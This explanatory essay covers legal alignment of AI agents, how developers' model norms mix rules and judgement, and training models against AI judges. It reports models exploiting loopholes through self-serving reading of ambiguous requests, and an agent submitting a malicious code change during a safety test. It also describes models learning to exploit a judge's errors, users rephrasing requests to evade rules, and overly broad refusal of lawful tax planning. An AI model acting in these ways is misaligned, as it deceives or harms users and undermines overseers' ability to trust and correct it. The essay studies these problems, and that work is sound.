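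One proposal is to give agents "a strong motivation to obey the law", unlike Holmes's bad man, who obeys only to avoid the consequences of disobeying. If developers could reliably produce such a motivation, it would work even where nobody could catch or punish the agent. Lawfare's proceedings add that law has advantages over morality as a target, since it comes from recognised sources, is often more precise, and has procedures for settling disputes over meaning.

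An agent that refuses to break the law can still game it by keeping to the law's words. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats the method of interpretation as one of the choices developers have to make. An agent that reads tax law literally could recommend Ann and Ben's partnership as lawful, while one that reads the law for its purpose would object. Clients who wanted a low tax bill would prefer the literal agent. But an agent that refused every arrangement with a tax advantage would deny people tax planning that the law allows. Kolt and colleagues call obedience to law a "lower bound" for AI behaviour, and they don't expect it to replace other safeguards.

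The agent also has to interpret the law when it has its own reasons to prefer one reading. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* tested models whose instructions conflicted with what a user wanted. Some models interpreted the user's ambiguous request in the way that suited their instructions, for example by taking "some" to mean one when the user probably meant more. Experiments have found similar self-serving interpretation in people, and a purposive standard leaves more room for it than a precise rule does.

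Interpretation is one difficulty, and another is that an agent may do something plainly harmful. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project.

### Rules and judgement in developers' own norms

AI developers already combine rules and standards in different ways when they write norms for their models. Anthropic, which published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, wants Claude to understand the reasons for its norms so that it can apply broad principles in unforeseen situations. It reserves bright lines, which it calls "hard constraints", for a few especially high-stakes kinds of behaviour that Claude should never engage in. The company accepts that rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but worries that a model may apply them badly in unexpected cases. Shany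 notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples.

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow a chain of command when instructions from the company, developers and users conflict. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), developers and users cannot override some hard rules, mostly prohibitions, but they can change other norms that are set as defaults. For unclear cases, the *Model Spec* lists considerations to weigh, such as whether an action is reversible and proportionate to the task, and gives borderline examples. In one, the model should help write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification.

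OpenAI thinks explicit norms will still matter when models are much more capable, because intelligence alone can't settle disagreements about values. Published rules also let outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. This makes it harder for a model to justify breaking a specific norm by appealing to a grand purpose.

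Anthropic and OpenAI are guarding against somewhat different failures. Anthropic explains the reasons for its norms, so that a model is less likely to follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. The risk with judgement is that a model will rationalize an exception, and OpenAI's fixed chain of command makes that harder. Both companies combine rules with judgement. OpenAI wants models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and Anthropic uses bright lines where a mistake would be worst.

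Someone who wants forbidden help can rephrase a request to avoid a precise rule, or invent innocent circumstances to get it from a model that uses judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that its models rarely have full information about a user's situation, so their judgements often depend on information that the user controls.

### Training against an AI judge

Developers have to train models to follow these norms, and some do this with an AI judge. In a method called Constitutional AI, one model compares two answers and picks the one that better follows a written principle. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model in training to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This optimizes the model against the judge's decisions, so if the judge consistently misapplies a principle, the model can learn to exploit the mistake.

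AI judges often disagree about what such principles require. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five openly available models judge whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. A developer who changed judges could therefore end up with a model that behaves differently under the same constitution.

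He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell all the judges to interpret a rule the same way, for example narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. This usually helped in tests on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, though the best method of interpretation varied from rule to rule.

The other was to rewrite rules. They had one model apply each rule using 12 methods of interpretation, and measured disagreement on a scale from 0, where all 12 readings agree, to 1, where they split evenly. A single dissenting reading scores about 0.41. A rule that answers must "respect everyone's privacy" and several other rights scored 0.345 on average. A version that they must "not infringe upon" those rights scored 0.096.

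Most reviewers of the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new wording arguably requires less. Suppose a user is about to post a friend's home address and asks the model only to correct the spelling. Respecting the friend's privacy might mean warning the user, but a model that corrects the spelling without a warning arguably hasn't infringed it. He and his colleagues acknowledge that greater agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. In this case, the judges would have less to disagree about under the revised rule, but the model could get full marks without warning the user.
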